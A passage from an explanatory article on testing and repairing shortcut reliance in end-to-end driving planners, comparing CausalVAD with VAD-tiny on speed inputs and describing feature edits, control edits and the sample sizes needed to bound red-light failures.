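| Closed-loop success rate (Bench2Drive) | 14.2% | 19.4% |

CausalVAD did better on every measure but still depends on the speed input. Setting the speed to zero multiplied its error by about nine, much as it did for VAD-tiny. The improvement is clearer at the absurd speed of 100 metres per second, which multiplied CausalVAD's error by 11 and VAD-tiny's by 25. Tang and colleagues trained CausalVAD from scratch, so it is a new model rather than a corrected version of the old one.

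Editing a model's internal features avoids retraining, but it can also change behavior that wasn't faulty. When Motzkus and Bernhard removed three features from GTRS, the planner collided less often but also made less progress. An edit that stopped a model from using the lead car as a sign of a red light might also stop it from braking for that car.

After any repair, the engineer has to rerun the whole test, including the control edit, because a retrained model may have replaced the lead car with another stand-in for the traffic light, such as the crossing traffic that usually moves while the light is red. The engineer should also check that the model still stops for stationary cars and sets off at green lights. The scenes must be new, because a model trained on the original 200, or a repair chosen for its results on them, will look better than it is.

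Suppose the repaired model drives on in 6 of 200 new scenes without the lead car, and in 4 of 200 with the control edit. The difference is one percentage point, down from 13, with an interval from about −2 to 4. The model might therefore still run as many as 4 per cent of such red lights because the lead car is missing. Showing that a failure happens less than once in 1,000 scenes takes about 3,000 independent scenes with no failures.
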